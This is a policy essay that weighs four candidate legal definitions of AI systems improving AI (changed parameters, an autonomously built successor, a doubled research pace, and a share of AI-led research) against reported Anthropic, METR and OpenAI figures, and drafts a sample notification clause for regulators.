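| Better tools and memory | Misses | Misses | Covers, if the pace doubles | Covers only AI-led research on them |
| AI-made training material | Misses | Misses | Covers, if the pace doubles | Probably covers |
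| Learning in use | Probably covers | Misses | Covers, if the pace doubles | Misses |
| AI-designed chips and low-level code | Misses | Misses | Unclear | Misses work done by suppliers |
| Ordinary tuning | Covers on a broad reading, wrongly | Leaves out, rightly | Leaves out, rightly | May cover, wrongly |

### Changing its own parameters

The parameter definition covers a model that learns in use, but it misses improvements made outside the parameters. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 engineering tasks, spends a month building up notes and programs, and then solves 70. That gain matters to anyone worried about what the model can do, even though its parameters haven't changed.

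The words "system" and "its own" cause more trouble. In ordinary training, a separate program measures the model's errors and adjusts its parameters. If "system" means only the model, then no model changes its own parameters, and the definition excludes even the one that learns every night. If "system" includes the training program, the definition covers practically every neural network ever trained, ordinary tuning, and even an email filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk.

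A developer could easily avoid the definition by saving the adjusted parameters as a new model every morning and retiring the previous one. The old British cloning ban had a similar weakness, because it covered replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell but not the nucleus of an egg.

### Building a successor alone

Many people who talk about recursive self-improvement mean something like the successor definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says the company has not reached that point. IANS reports that Representative Ro Khanna, who wants to ban such systems, described them to NBC as "AI that can train itself" and said nobody could yet build one.

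This definition covers none of the six developments, because in each a person still sets the goal, approves the code or starts the training run. It is right to exclude ordinary tuning, but a great deal can change while people remain involved.

Anthropic says that in May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

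The company also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day checking code would need eight hours to check eight times as much with the same care. If she still spends one hour, she approves every change but understands much less of what she approves, and the successor definition treats this the same as the eight-hour review.

People can also remain involved while research speeds up enormously. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. The project now takes

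10 + 90 ÷ 10 = 19 days,

which is more than five times as fast, with people still doing all of their original ten days. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, made this kind of objection in May when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February. It found that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Choosing what to do next still seems to be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a wrong direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude judged whether their suggestions were better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for its best model of the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where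 the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's claims also fall outside the successor definition. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities".

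The successor definition might suit a ban on the final step, since it would hardly ever cover harmless work. But it would work poorly as a warning, because it would apply only after people were no longer involved in the process.

### A doubling of the pace

Anthropic's safety policy already uses a threshold similar to the pace definition, which gives the definition something like a trial. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

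In its August public risk report, Anthropic accepted that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

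METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, published on 5 November, that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

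That same week Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. If a legal duty had depended on the doubling, Anthropic and its regulator could have argued through the autumn over the difference between 1.97 and 2.

The size of the acceleration would have been open to dispute. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave it as 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

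The word "attributable" is even harder to apply. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace only to 1.72 on its own. If the definition requires AI to account for the whole doubling, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25, assuming AI's share stays at 80 per cent. If AI need only be the main cause of a doubling, a pace of 2 would be enough.

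The baseline also matters. If a law applied only when the pace of progress doubled from one year to the next, it would miss a developer whose pace rose by 80 per cent every year, even though that developer would be moving 3.24 times as fast after two years. Anthropic's policy avoids this by comparing with a fixed period, but it would still miss a case in which AI makes up for a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI restores it, AI is responsible for half of all progress although the pace has not risen.

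AI-designed chips pose a similar problem. They give the developer extra compute, which Anthropic's policy treats as an alternative to AI doing research when explaining faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it measured. In future, an investigator might have to find out whether AI designed the chips.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision on the grounds that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up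 could help others go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would soon report where it stands against its own policy. A regulator would need the power to see the evidence without publishing it.

The pace definition handles new techniques better than the other three. It applies whether the gain comes from code, tools, training material or something nobody has thought of yet, and it excludes ordinary tuning. But nobody can apply it precisely, so a researcher planning next month's work cannot tell whether she has a legal duty.

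### Leading a share of the research

Anthropic also publishes a figure much like the one in the share definition. It says that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj describes the scale behind this number in *AI is now building AI*. The research group Epoch AI designed the scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

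Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that level 5 would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what work to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

Work that a human has approved still counts under the share definition, which is its main advantage over the successor definition. The share definition would also have given an early warning, since the share passed 25 per cent while Anthropic was still saying publicly that the pace had not doubled. But more than 90 per cent of the company's research is at level 3 or above, so the measured share depends heavily on where the line is drawn between close direction and a general instruction. A company near the legal limit could try to stay under it by asking staff to write longer instructions.

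Small changes in classification can shift the measured share of AI research that AI leads. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. If each of the 378 categories counted equally, moving four of them from "leads" to "collaborates" would lower the share Claude leads from 26 per cent to just under 25.

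The share of research tasks that AI leads also does not measure how much the research matters. Anthropic says that Claude made over 800 fixes to its software in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Much of such work would not have happened without AI. If AI leads 20 of a laboratory's 80 research tasks and then takes on 40 new minor clean-up jobs, its share rises from 25 to 50 per cent, even though the important research is done as before.

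Measuring the AI share of work by hours instead of tasks gives different results. By August, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents that individual Anthropic employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. That would make the AI share 86 per cent. However, the agents spent around 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the six agent hours for each employee hour included that waiting, only 1.2 of them were work, and the AI share falls to 55 per cent.

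Epoch AI has proposed a standard catalogue of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. A standard catalogue would make it harder for a company to choose a list that suits it, but the limit still wouldn't account for size. A three-person start-up that lets an AI assistant run most of its work on a small model would exceed the limit, while a leading developer at 24 per cent would not.

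The share definition also misses improvements that happen outside the developer's research. A model can learn from daily use without anyone doing a research task, and if a chip company uses AI to design better chips, the model developer's share stays the same. But ordinary tuning may count if the law defines AI loosely enough to include the tuning program. ControlAI's British draft defines AI systems broadly, covering those that adapt in ways their developers did not fully specify, so a fairly sophisticated tuning program might qualify.

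### A composite clause

A drafter could combine the pace definition, which applies whatever technique is used, with a list of what to look for. The sample clause below is an attempt at this. In this example, anyone who does "AI-driven development" must notify a regulator, keep records and admit inspectors, but the work itself is not a crime.

> (1) "AI-driven development" means work that, over any period of 12 months, makes AI systems materially more capable, or much cheaper to train or run, and that would probably have taken at least 50% longer without the help of AI systems.
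>
> (2) The work may include:
>
> (a) writing code to train or test AI systems;
>
> (b) producing training data, tasks or rewards;
>
> (c) choosing, designing or running experiments;
>
> (d) improving the tools, memory or instructions that a system uses;
>
> (e) adjusting a system based on its use;
>
> (f) designing chips or writing low-level code for AI systems;
>
> (g) any other activity, by whatever technique, that contributes to the result in subsection (1).
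>
> (3) The definition applies even if a person directs or approves the work.
>
> (4) The definition does not include:
>
> (a) an automated search among settings that a person has chosen in advance; or
>
> (b) work by anyone who spends less than £10 million a year on computing for AI, unless the regulator has notified them that this exception does not apply.
>
> (5) The minister may by regulations add to subsection (2) or narrow subsection (4). The regulations lapse after 60 days unless both Houses approve them. They may not change subsection (1) or create an offence.
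>
> (6) The regulator must review this section every 12 months and publish its advice. The minister must respond within 90 days. The section remains in force in the meantime.

Because paragraph (g) already covers any technique, new examples would mainly give people certainty. The power to narrow the exceptions is more important, since gaps in coverage are most likely to appear there.

The review has to come quickly. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If a legislature passed this clause in 2027 and first reviewed it three years later, the review would come well after that date. Reviews every six months would follow the technology more closely, but companies would barely have adapted to one version of the clause before the next arrived.

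### The clause against the six developments

When AI writes the training code, the clause applies even if a person approves every line. At METR's central figures it would cover Anthropic today. If the pace is 1.9 and AI is responsible for 0.72 of that, the pace without AI would be 1.18, and the same work would take

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as long,

which is above the limit of 1.5. But METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, with the same 80 per cent due to AI, the result is only about 1.2 and the clause does not apply. The clause therefore has the same sharp edge as the pace definition, only at a lower number, where a mistake matters less because it leads to a notification and not a ban.

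Paragraph (d) covers better tools and memory, even if the model itself doesn't change. It is difficult to decide who did the work. A bank that rents a model and lets it build up thousands of notes and small programs for the bank's business has arguably made an AI system more capable with AI's help. If the bank spends enough on computing, it has to notify a regulator that is mainly concerned with frontier developers.

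AI-made training material is the easiest case when the developer is large. When the developer is small, the spending exception complicates it. The exception exempts both a university group that trains a modest model on examples written by a larger one and a company that uses the same method to cheaply copy a leading model's abilities. The regulator can withdraw the exception, as the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold, but somebody first has to notice the company.

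It is less clear that the definition covers models that keep learning while in use. The 12-month period lets a regulator add up daily changes that would each be too small to matter. Paragraph (e) names the activity, but subsection (1) still requires that help from AI systems saved time, and when a model learns from its users' corrections, the improvement may come more from the users than from AI systems. A drafter could deem all such learning to count, but a large email provider might then have to report its junk filter.

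The definition needs the words "much cheaper to train or run" to cover chips, because a faster chip does not make any existing model more capable. Low-level code can matter as much as chips. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the average result was about three times as fast as the original, and by April 2026 a newer model reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic cautions that these are not real-world training gains, since they depend on how slow the original program is.

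The same words about cost make the clause too broad when combined with the catch-all phrase. If an AI system designs better cooling for a data centre, running a model there becomes cheaper, and the cooling engineers may have to notify the AI regulator. The clause may also have little effect on a chip designer in another country.

Exception (4)(a) covers ordinary tuning, but a developer could exploit it through the choice of settings. For example, the developer could run an automated search over "any training program of up to 1,000 lines". If the search discovered an entirely new training method, the developer would claim that it had only been tuning. Limiting the exception to numerical settings would not fully close this gap, because a computer stores every program as a number. The regulator would have to rely on purposive interpretation or ask the minister to narrow the exception.

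### The burden on ordinary research

The hardest part of applying the clause is estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. METR needed about 11 weeks and unusually good access to answer a similar question about one company, and its answer was still a wide range. Asking the staff is easier but unreliable. In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's overall pace had risen only about 1.9 times. METR treated the poll as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

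A regulator could require an experiment in which some teams do their usual work with AI and others without it. That would give better evidence, but it would slow part of the company's research, and the results might be out of date within months. It could also take a lot of record-keeping. In August, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions.

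The law would affect some research that its supporters want. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's results and those of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

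If better supervision also lets a developer train a more capable model, this project counts towards AI-driven development. During a sample week in July, safety work took about 12 per cent of the computing power in Anthropic's AI-driven research, compared with 6 per cent in its AI research as a whole. A duty to notify would probably be a small burden on such projects, but a ban with the same wording could stop them. Exempting safety research would help only if a regulator could tell it apart from other research, which may be difficult because a method for supervising a stronger model can also be used to train one.
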